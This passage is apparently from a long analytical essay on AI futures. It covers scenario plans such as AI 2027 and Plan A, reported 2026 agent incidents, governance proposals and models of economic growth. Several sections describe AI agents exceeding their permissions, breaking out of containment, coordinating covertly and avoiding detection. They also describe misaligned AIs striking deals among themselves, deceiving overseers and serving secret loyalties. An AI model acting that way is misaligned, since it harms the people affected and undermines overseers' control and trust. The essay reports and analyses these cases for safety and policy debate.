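Oil states offer some evidence about voters. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and remains one, so strong institutions can survive when a government relies less on taxing its citizens' work. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials. No government has yet been able to do without its citizens in all these roles, so the effect of that change is untested.

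Owners seem better protected than voters, since AI profits would flow to them. But Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In that case, owners of old assets lost to people who owned faster-growing ones, so it does not show that humans as a whole can lose to their own machines. If AI systems reliably obeyed their owners, the more likely result would be control by a few people.

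Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners could supervise AI labour that is too fast, extensive and complex to follow. Participants in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disagree about how much better alignment would help. One calls current technical plans necessary but insufficient. Another objects and brings up corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction from people. Corrigible systems would let owners and governments change course but would not make them want to, and a company that often changed course might fall behind one that rarely did.

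### Would rival AI systems protect people?

If several companies or countries have powerful AI, their systems might expose one another's plots, or at least prevent any one of them from taking over. Something like this happens in *AI 2027* when Agent-3 reports on Agent-4. But later, the Chinese system is the only party that fully understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning anyone. Its goals also conflict with its makers' goals, and the two AIs would rather divide the future than fight over it.

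That reply works only if all the leading systems are misaligned. One strong system that sided with people could reveal the plot. Even a misaligned system might reveal it if it expected a better deal from humans than from a stronger AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligent systems would have better ways than humans to enforce agreements, which would favour a deal between AIs. Nobody has observed such bargaining.

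The number of competitors also matters. *AI 2027* has one dominant American company, but by early 2026 the race looked closer than that. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong American rivals one month behind it. More competitors mean more systems that could inform on each other, but also that a company that pauses to investigate a warning loses its lead after a month.

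In gradual scenarios, competition drives the loss of human control and offers little protection against it. Companies and armies hand decisions to AI because their rivals do. Competition might prevent any single AI from dominating while still pushing people out of all the competing organisations.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Until recently, the debate about AI acting against its makers' wishes rested mostly on theory and small experiments. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, nobody ordered the attack. While trying to complete their assigned tasks, the agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate and looked for ways around the restrictions meant to contain them. By late September, OpenAI had notified more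 than 100 organisations that its models may have affected them. Google, Meta and Anthropic also acknowledged unauthorised access by their models and traced it to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet.

Independent testers have seen similar behaviour. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that one tried to trick a person into running malicious code. By May 2026, the research nonprofit METR had collected as many as 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*. In some, the agents tried to avoid detection.

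These cases support part of the second link in the race ending. Training can evidently produce agents that treat a restriction as an obstacle to the task, and large numbers of them can coordinate in ways their developers did not intend. Some agents did similar things during ordinary research, so the behavior is not just a product of tests of hacking ability. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes agents that had to find public information and tried other means when the normal route failed. In one case, they tried unsuccessfully to hack a Department of Education website.

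The incidents do not show the rest of that link. The agents pursued goals that people had given them, but used means that people had not allowed. Nothing in these reports suggests that the agents had a lasting goal of gaining power or tried to shape a successor system. The disclosures do not establish that agents compromised any sensitive American government system, and the research group Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the wider activity to OpenAI. The incidents would probably count as deviation, the mildest of the three degrees on the scale used by Stix and colleagues, because people could still stop the agents and no reported damage comes near the threshold for a national-level event.

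The incidents are also mixed evidence on whether people would notice. Companies, journalists and outside researchers found them and made them public, which is better than the secrecy in much of *AI 2027*. But OpenAI conceded that warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach could have prompted an earlier response. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic had an AI agent search 141,000 test transcripts for unauthorised access, and that the search found three incidents but missed a fourth. If developers rely on AI for checks at this scale, a system that was actively hiding its behaviour would be harder to catch. Anthropic reported no such concealment in the missed case.

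These incidents have little bearing on the gradual route, because people could lose influence through AI systems that never exceed their permissions. A smaller episode in Mint's account is more relevant. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, had let Meta's Muse agent act for him and believed that it would still ask before accepting an offer. It accepted $600 for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. He then discovered that he had set its permission to "Always". Better evidence would come from the kind of figures that Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to collect, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision.

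## How do scenarios keep humans in control, and which humans?

Humans keep control of AI in the other ending of *AI 2027*, but only ten to twenty people hold it. Later proposals aim to spread control across more companies and countries, prevent anyone from building superintelligence for now, or get the benefits of AI from systems that do less on their own. They differ in how long they would hold AI back and in who would decide when to go further.

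### A committee in charge

In the "slowdown" ending by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the committee's vote leads OpenBrain to cut off the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate, so the copies have to write to each other in English. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English that people can read, so its overseers would notice any serious plotting. It makes AI research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By January 2028 the researchers have found a training method that produces an aligned system, Safer-2, which can help them check stronger successors.

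The rescue works only if Safer-1's readable reasoning reflects what it is really doing and a better training method is found within about three months. If either condition fails, people may end up no safer than in the race ending.

Slowing down also shrinks OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. To protect the rest, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to effectively shut down the AGI projects of five American rivals. Most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain's written rules for its AI seem to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command. An aligned AI would therefore obey them, and some of them start to fantasise about taking over the world.

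Kokotajlo and colleagues describe several ways someone could use AI to seize power. An executive could give the AI a secret loyalty and have it build successors with the same loyalty. A president could claim command of military AI and use it in a coup. A politician with superhuman advisers could outmanoeuvre rivals who have none. All of these methods work better if the AI is obedient, so solving alignment would make them more dangerous.

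The committee responds by setting rules for itself. It now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve changes to the AI's rules, and every member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI. These rules protect members from each other but do much less to protect anyone outside the committee. In February 2028 the President consults the committee, rejects a compromise with China and chooses to race for victory, at the risk of nuclear war. Only a few humans are in control in this scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they do not recommend this course.

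### Plan A, from the deal to the handover

AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as its recommended alternative to both endings. Its six authors, led by Thomas Larsen, call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen said he wanted developing superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

The turning point comes in 2029, when the United States proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes what follows in detail. Companies and chip factories declare their large purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Declarations start with firms that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, at a cost of about $100 million. At first, about 1% of chip sales cannot be traced to a final location. Satellite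 images help find half of those chips, and the governments offer cash and legal amnesty for the rest. All new training pauses, but people can keep using existing models. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined the arrangement, called the Consortium.

Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. The first is to buy time by slowing down whenever safety requires it. The second is total research transparency, under which developers publish nearly everything about how they train their models while customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders could then warn about unsafe work, and a company would find it much harder to hide a secret loyalty in its AI. The third is to spread AI widely, which follows largely from the first two, because dozens of companies in many countries can catch up if the leaders slow down and publish their methods. The fourth is reversibility, which means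 the world should be no worse off if the deal breaks down.

This answers the problem of the committee more directly than any rule about logs. No single group controls the only powerful AI, because competitors have similar systems and everyone can see how they were made. There is also no single world regulator. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing. The US and Chinese governments would still have far more say than anyone else. *Introducing Plan A* describes other governments as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in exchange for a share of the benefits.

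From the early 2030s, the two powers together raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, they stop raising the ceiling. The pause relies on containing these systems, since nobody yet knows whether they can be trusted. Billions of AI copies then work on alignment under human supervision. Meanwhile, the economy grows startlingly fast, and a citizens' dividend replaces lost wages.

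In the Plan A scenario, governments start handing power around 2040 to AI systems they have come to trust. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, separates two layers of government. Humans keep the policy layer, which covers day-to-day decisions. AI takes over the "sovereignty layer", including the final say over nuclear weapons, so that it can refuse if somebody attempts a coup or tries to launch missiles for no reason.

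Humans who keep control of policy may be unable to take back what they have handed to AI. In Hamamoto's account, AI ends up running so many institutions and so much equipment that people could no longer shut it all down if they wanted to. By then, the deliberate handover has become a loss of control, even if everybody is happy with it. Plan A therefore keeps humans in control for about a decade, and after that it depends on whether they used the time to build AI that deserves the power.

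### Too fast and too slow

Kokotajlo's main reason for slowing down is that a misaligned AI could hide the problem until it no longer needed to, so developers might find out too late to fix it by ordinary trial and error. He also expects several changes in how AI works on the way to superintelligence, some of which may force developers to stop and start again. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone, but that a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed.

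It is less obvious why anyone with these fears would want a deadline. Alexander gives four reasons:

- Agreements fall apart. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons was in suspension from 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Somebody may cheat. Alexander assumes that 1.5% of computing power stays hidden, and reports an estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive advantage.
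- Chips and algorithms improve. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspecting large data centres will no longer be enough.
- The world has other problems, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, that AI might help prevent.

The first three are reasons to finish while the agreement still works. They are hard to reconcile with another part of the plan, which allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. In 2040, a government could find both that going ahead is unsafe and that the agreement is about to collapse. Alexander thinks the pressure would ease after the handover. If trusted AI systems then said that superintelligence should wait until 2100, he would wait.

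### Plans B, C, D and S

The scenario also describes what happens if the United States chooses differently. Under Plan B, it sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra time on safety. The President merges the leading American laboratories into one project, other countries cannot verify what it is doing, and cyberattacks escalate to physical sabotage. Under Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead to work on safety, but its competitors catch up within months. The story then follows the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed and leads to the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. Plan S is an indefinite halt.

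Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compares the plans in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. The table gives his estimates as Hamamoto recorded them in October 2026. C+ is a version of Plan C in which the government also regulates AI domestically.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
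|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | About 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate at home | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend some of the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: halt | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

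The three middle columns show Lifland's medians if somebody seriously attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range across five authors. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A beats B, C and D.

A future without an AI takeover can still fall short of great. If every great future requires avoiding takeover, we can estimate the chance that a future without one is great by dividing the column for great futures by the column for avoiding takeover. That chance is about 58% under Plan A and 40% under Plan D. Plan A's larger advantage in these estimates comes from preventing takeover, and spreading power among more people seems to add less.

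The authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt). They agree more closely on Plan A, at 70–81%. An earlier set of plans by Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7% under a ten-year slowdown with strong international cooperation. The plans aren't identical, but estimates that vary this much are based more on opinion than on measurement.

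Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors put the odds of it or something like it happening at 5–20%, a little higher than the range Hamamoto found later. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate. He sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. These figures imply only about a 4–17% chance that the world follows something like Plan A and escapes catastrophe.

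The authors consider Plan S the strongest alternative to Plan A and think it might be better. A halt is simpler, so regulators would be less likely to get it wrong. But the authors think it would probably collapse within a decade or so, and that alignment research would have made less progress by then because researchers would have had only older systems to study. The choice depends on how long an agreement could last and how much alignment research needs advanced AI.

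### Halting superintelligence, or building tools

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, has drafted an agreement for a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone can use to train an AI:

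- Above about 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a new system.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and the coalition monitors them.
- Below 10²², they need no permission.

Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI, and the agreement exempts safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

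These limits would not hold for long if better algorithms let developers do more with less computation, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for governments to check through interviews and whistleblowers. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after alignment research has a years-long record of solving its problems.

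A small executive council, at first just the two superpowers, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept this because it reflects who has power over AI today and makes the rules easier to change. Most governments would have little say over when the halt ends. But a bad decision by the council would be easier to survive than one by the committee in *AI 2027*, because the council would not command a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet. They thought it would work technically if governments adopted it in 2025, but they expected that advances in AI would weaken it.

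People might be able to halt the most capable systems and still get most of what they want from them. Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, has published a "Tool AI" pathway by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, in which developers build powerful systems that assist people and have little capacity to act on their own. The pathway explores whether such tools could deliver many of the benefits expected from AGI. Petrini and Erkers based it on interviews with experts and do not present it as the one preferred outcome. The institute also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on questions about the pathway's milestones, so people can later check parts of it.

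Tools would leave decisions with people more reliably than agents do, because a person has to take each step. But they don't determine which people make the decisions. A government could use very good tools for surveillance, and a company could refuse to share them. Competition also makes it hard for companies to build only tools. The companies behind the agent incidents of 2026 were building autonomous systems because customers and researchers find them useful. A firm that stuck to tools would have to give up that advantage or persuade its rivals to stick to tools too.

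### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Semafor compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. The story does assume an unusually wise American government. But Alexander stresses that every other country behaves naturally, and tries to thwart the United States when it has reason to. China accepts the deal because it shares many American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

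Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that would attract Beijing to a deal, such as access to American algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Better inspections would not help, since the dispute is about relative power.

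Kokotajlo answers that the leading country has more to fear from its own AI than it had from its own nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on its owner, and a president cannot easily use one to become a dictator at home. He adds that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated closely in the Second World War while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. This example is a good reply to anyone who thinks rivals can never cooperate, but a weaker one to Friedman. Both countries knew they had a common enemy in the war, whereas the argument about AI works only if American leaders already believe that superintelligence threatens them too.

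The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing at length how governments would monitor computing power after signing, but including almost nothing on how they would permit or forbid a particular use of it. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, more like a wartime alliance than a treaty. That might work well between two governments that want the same thing, but it gives citizens and smaller countries no obvious way to challenge a decision, and officials no rule for settling disagreements.

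Other critics see the plan as authoritarian. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi accepts that dealing with big problems often has real downsides, but replies that this does not make such measures authoritarian and that the plan reflects a serious effort to limit those downsides. The plan's openness helps because more people could see how those in charge were using their power, though it would not by itself let them overturn a bad decision.

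### What if the deal collapses?

Under the Plan A deal, the world keeps building data centres while it holds AI research back. If the deal failed, developers could immediately use all that hardware to develop superintelligence. Kokotajlo accepts that they might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began, so the race would be faster than the one the deal had stopped.

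The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival's military could reach them. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy them rather than lose them. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Both countries would lose the hardware they had gained since the deal, and neither would have to attack a city.

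Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that neither country may want to carry out the threat. If the United States breaks the deal, China can either trigger the destruction of both countries' data centres or leave them intact and join the race. Destruction would immediately hurt Chinese citizens and companies. It also would not close the gap, because the United States could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere first. The threat is credible only if China's leaders remain convinced that a fast intelligence explosion is too dangerous for anyone to attempt.

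This seems the most damaging technical objection, because the deterrent would be weakest when the deal was most likely to fail, which is when the two sides no longer agreed about the danger. Governments could reduce the problem by limiting how much computing power exists, as well as what developers do with it. That would leave less hardware to misuse if the deal collapsed, but also less AI for ordinary purposes, and so less to offer the people and companies whose support the deal needs.

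### Publishing dangerous research

Total transparency helps outsiders catch a reckless laboratory, but it also gives everyone else the laboratory's knowledge. A published method might let a small group build something dangerous without a large data centre. Plan A anticipates this risk and proposes that most progress come from larger training runs and less from cleverer algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw a published method. Publication also reduces the reward for finding a better algorithm, because the finder can't keep it secret.

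That reply depends on dangerous AI continuing to need a lot of hardware. Alexander does not expect this to last, which is one reason he wants the plan to reach its goals within a few decades. Scher and colleagues would rather stop the research altogether. Their approach is safer if somebody is close to a much more efficient algorithm. But it makes secret work harder to notice, because scientists outside the ban would know less about what to look for, and it gives the enforcers more power over what people can study.

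### What governments and laboratories did in 2026

By mid-2026, the two governments were at least talking about the hardware. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, export controls on advanced chips drew close attention, according to Fudan University. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a late addition to the trip. Negotiating over who may buy chips is still far from jointly tracking them. Export controls fit Plans B and C+ better, because they help one country stay ahead. Semafor reported in July that China's top diplomat said Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation. Such a body could administer a later agreement, but without inspectors it would not resemble the Consortium.

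People inside AI companies also pushed for a slowdown. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Evaluators would give a few outsiders access to some research, while Plan A would make nearly all of it public.

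OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* is unusually direct in saying that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. This would rule out giving final authority to a committee half made up of executives. The blueprint doesn't say what democracies should agree with China, which any of the international plans would have to settle.

Hamamoto thinks the present is closest to Plan D, and Plan A also describes that as the most likely path. Larsen gives it 50%, and the other four who made estimates give it 25–30%. They have adjusted their advice accordingly. In August, AI Futures Project suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then seek an international deal. Its options included temporarily pausing improvements to the most capable models and allowing only models at least nine months old to automate AI research.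 On 30 September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading laboratories use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race considerably.

Slowing down alone would be easier for the United States than persuading Beijing to do the same, but it might not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause. Kokotajlo is more hopeful because he thinks Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and ideas, so an American slowdown would slow them too. If he is wrong, Washington would soon face the same choice it faces in 2029 in Plan A, but with a smaller lead to bargain with.

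## How fast could the economy grow?

Slowing AI down, as several of these plans propose, means giving up some economic growth for a while. Economists disagree widely about how much. Low estimates are that AI could add about a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, and high estimates are that the economy could grow many times faster than any large economy has for long.

These differences compound. Over 25 years, growth of 1.8% a year multiplies output by about 1.6, 5% multiplies it by 3.4, and 18% multiplies it by 63. BCG's four worlds range from 1.8% to 5%, while the 18% rate comes from a model in which machines can do all human work. The outcome also depends on when fast growth starts. An economy that grew by 2% a year until 2040 and by 18% a year for the next decade would be about 7 times as large in 2050 as in 2025.

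Economists usually measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year.

### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025) distinguishes two ways AI could speed up growth. Machines could make goods without people or do research without people.

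In most production today, machines and workers need each other. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one can replace the other. A common formula, in a simplified version that gives both equal weight, is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on) and L is labour. Suppose K and L both start at 1, so output is also 1, and capital then rises a hundredfold while labour stays the same. If ε is 0.5, output rises only to 1.98, and no amount of capital could push it past 2, because there aren't enough workers to go with the machines. If ε is 2, output rises to about 30. If machines can replace workers perfectly, it rises to 50.5.

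Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that ε, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 1 or below today. Long-run growth has therefore depended on technology that makes each worker more productive, which has improved by about 2% a year in rich countries. They call AI transformative if it makes capital such a good substitute for labour that investment alone can drive growth.

In the limiting case, machines do everything, including building more machines. Output is then roughly Y = AK, where A is what one unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output, and a share d of the capital wears out each year, then

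growth rate = sA − d

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume that a unit of capital produces half its own value each year (A = 0.5) and that 10% of capital wears out (d = 0.1). If people saved a quarter of output, a fairly ordinary rate, the economy would grow by 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 2.5% a year. The 18% annual growth in their AGI scenarios requires people to save 56% of output. People in the model do so because the return on investment is so high, but nobody knows whether real people would.

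In this formula, full automation leads to explosive growth only if saving is very high or machines can reproduce themselves quickly. With saving at a quarter of output, A would have to be 1.12 for growth to reach 18%.

A could well rise. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1 lifts growth from 2.5% to 15% at the same saving rate, because wear and tear stays at 10%. Companies would have strong reasons to raise A once labour shortages no longer limited what their machines could produce. If A kept rising, the growth rate would keep rising too.

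Trammell and Korinek expect that an economy like this will probably arrive even if robots never get cheaper, because rising wages will eventually make expensive robots worth buying. This argument can't be used to predict a date, and the change could come well after 2050.

### AI that speeds up research

The second mechanism works through ideas. Trammell and Korinek start from a standard equation for technological progress:

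g = c × R^λ / T^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, T is its current level, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At lower values it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

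The number of human researchers must keep growing to sustain steady progress. If AIs do the research, better technology raises output, which pays for more AI researchers, who improve technology further. This feedback accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if λ is smaller.

Suppose that λ is 1 and technology doubles, so the economy can support twice as many AI researchers. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimate that λ/β is about 1/3 for the economy as a whole, which makes β about 3. Further progress is then eight times as hard, so with only twice the researchers it slows to a quarter of its earlier pace. In semiconductors, the ratio seems to be about 5, so progress gets only about 15% harder and twice the researchers make it about 74% faster. Estimates for AI software are also above 1. But Trammell and Korinek warn that the figures for chips and software leave out contributions from other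 industries, which would make these fields look more self-sustaining than they are.

Even where the feedback fades, there could be a temporary boom. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The boom might last long enough to produce machines that can replace people in production too.

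Limits on research might also slow growth. Some experiments have to happen one after another, however many researchers are available. Researchers may also need information that comes only from making and using things in the real world. Companies could have less reason to invest in research, because a rival's next invention would soon wipe out the profits from their own.

In an older report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, Tom Davidson considers many such objections and still concludes that AI could plausibly cause explosive growth. Davidson also finds stagnation highly plausible, because the number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while the growth rate of output per person has only stayed constant.

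The two mechanisms are much stronger together. When machines can do research, growth keeps accelerating if λ/(1 − α) is larger than β, where α measures how much output depends on capital. At today's α of about a third, with λ = 1 and β = 3, the ratio is 1.5, so the feedback fades. If machines also take over production and α rises to 0.95, the ratio is 20 and growth keeps accelerating. An intelligence explosion inside AI laboratories could therefore leave the wider economy growing at a fairly modest rate until robots can do physical work as well.

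### From a tenth of a point to 18%

Two more recent studies put numbers on these mechanisms. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme worlds. In Tool World, AI only assists people, while in Agent World it can replace workers and researchers and copy itself. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme change in the United States up to 2030, without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in what people expect from it, though the authors say the views are their own and give the inputs behind each scenario.

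The table also includes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, as Sytsma reports it, and three of Korinek and Suh's scenarios.

| Scenario | Growth of output per year | Period | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.10–0.16 points above the baseline | A decade | AI improves production but not research |
| Modest change | 2.4% | The year to 2030 | AI affects 4% of tasks |
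| Substantial change | 5.4% | The year to 2030 | AI affects 12% of tasks |
| Extreme change | 15.4% | The year to 2030 | AI affects 30% of tasks |
| Tool World | 2.0% | Average for 2025–2045 | AI only assists people |
| Agent World | 5.8% (median 4.6%) | Average for 2025–2045 | AI agents are safe and can replace people |
| Business as usual | About 2% | Long run | Some tasks always stay too hard for machines |
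| Baseline AGI | 18% | Long run | Machines can do every task within 20 years |
| Aggressive AGI | 18% | Long run | Machines can do every task within 5 years |

The growth rates aren't directly comparable, because some describe a single year, some a 20-year average and some a permanent state.

The lower estimates mostly come from multiplying the share of work AI affects by how much AI raises productivity in that work. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of such estimates, quotes one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work is 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%. Spread over ten years, this adds about 1.7% a year, after which the boost ends unless AI also speeds up innovation.

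Korinek and colleagues multiply the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of those tasks for which people use it, and the gain on each. Each input is 2.5 to 3 times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, so their product is about 20 times larger. The effect on GDP in 2030 grows by about the same factor, from 1.6% to 32% above what it would be without AI. People who disagree only moderately about each input could therefore reach very different forecasts for GDP.

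The extreme scenario reaches 15.4% growth without rapid progress in robotics because AI spreads through office work within a few years. Research contributes very little, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Growth would probably slow once AI had taken over most office work, unless robots or automated research then provided a new source of growth. The result also depends on how readily investors can supply more capital, and reasonable alternative assumptions put GDP in 2030 between 21% and 43% above the path without AI.

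Korinek and Suh model what happens when automation is complete. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do harder tasks each year. If there is a limit to how hard human tasks get, machines can eventually do all of them and growth rises to 18%. If there are always harder tasks left, and machines become able to do them only slowly, growth can stay near 2% indefinitely. In a short summary of the model, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek stresses that the outcome depends heavily on the complexity of the remaining tasks and the speed of AI progress.

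Sytsma ran the RAND model 1,000 times with different inputs. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, but the median gap was only 2.6 points. In 2045, Agent World's output was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a few runs with extraordinary growth greatly raise this average. Compounding the median growth rates over the 20 years makes Agent World only about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, where agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

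The gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma tries values that differ by a factor of a thousand and calls this input highly speculative, with no direct evidence behind it. Most of the gains also come when agents do over 90% of research, and the gains are small when agents do less than a quarter. An economy that adopted agents cautiously might therefore get much less than a proportional share of the benefit.

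Sytsma assumes that AI agents are safe and that the economy adapts to them without disruption, so the gap is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. Under these assumptions, Tool World would need other advantages, most obviously greater safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the growth it gives up by 2045.

In AI Futures Project's Plan A, output reportedly comes close to doubling every year. If a quarter of output is saved and 10% of capital wears out each year, growth of 100% a year would require A = 4.4, almost nine times Korinek and Suh's value. The average piece of capital, whether a robot, a road or a power station, would have to produce output equal to its own value in less than three months. AI Futures Project thinks the plan is plausible, but its opinion is not independent evidence that such growth is feasible.

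### What could hold growth back

A common objection to the high figures is that an economy grows only as fast as its slowest essential part. If AI can design a house in a second but people still have to build it, houses won't get built much faster. As the other steps get cheaper, more of the spending goes to the slow one.

This objection is strong, but growth can continue even if some tasks always need people, as long as machines keep taking over more of the remaining tasks. Suppose that machines do a share b of all tasks at almost no cost, only people can do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Workers can move into the remaining tasks, and maximum output is proportional to 1/(1 − b)². If the share of tasks left to people falls from 10% to 5%, maximum output quadruples. If that share halves every 25 years, maximum output grows by 5.7% a year, and if it halves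 every ten years, by about 15%. This source of growth stops if automation stalls. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining tasks, which may require years of training.

The research group Epoch AI tested bottlenecks of this kind in its GATE model. The group's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth usually still accelerated greatly, even with bottlenecks much tighter than the default. But the default settings also gave growth of 23% in 2027, which the group considered extremely unlikely. The model's developers took this as a sign that it left out important obstacles. If so, the test is weaker evidence that growth would accelerate despite task bottlenecks.

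Energy sets a distant physical limit on growth. According to Trammell and Korinek, humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth in sunlight. Energy use would take at least 50 years to reach that total if it rose in step with output at 18% a year, or little more than 12 years if it doubled annually. Using all of that energy would leave no sunlight for crops. In some scenarios, industry avoids this limit by moving into space. The nearer problem is building enough power stations. Sytsma cites an estimate that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times their 2022 level, and notes that the RAND model has no explicit energy limit.

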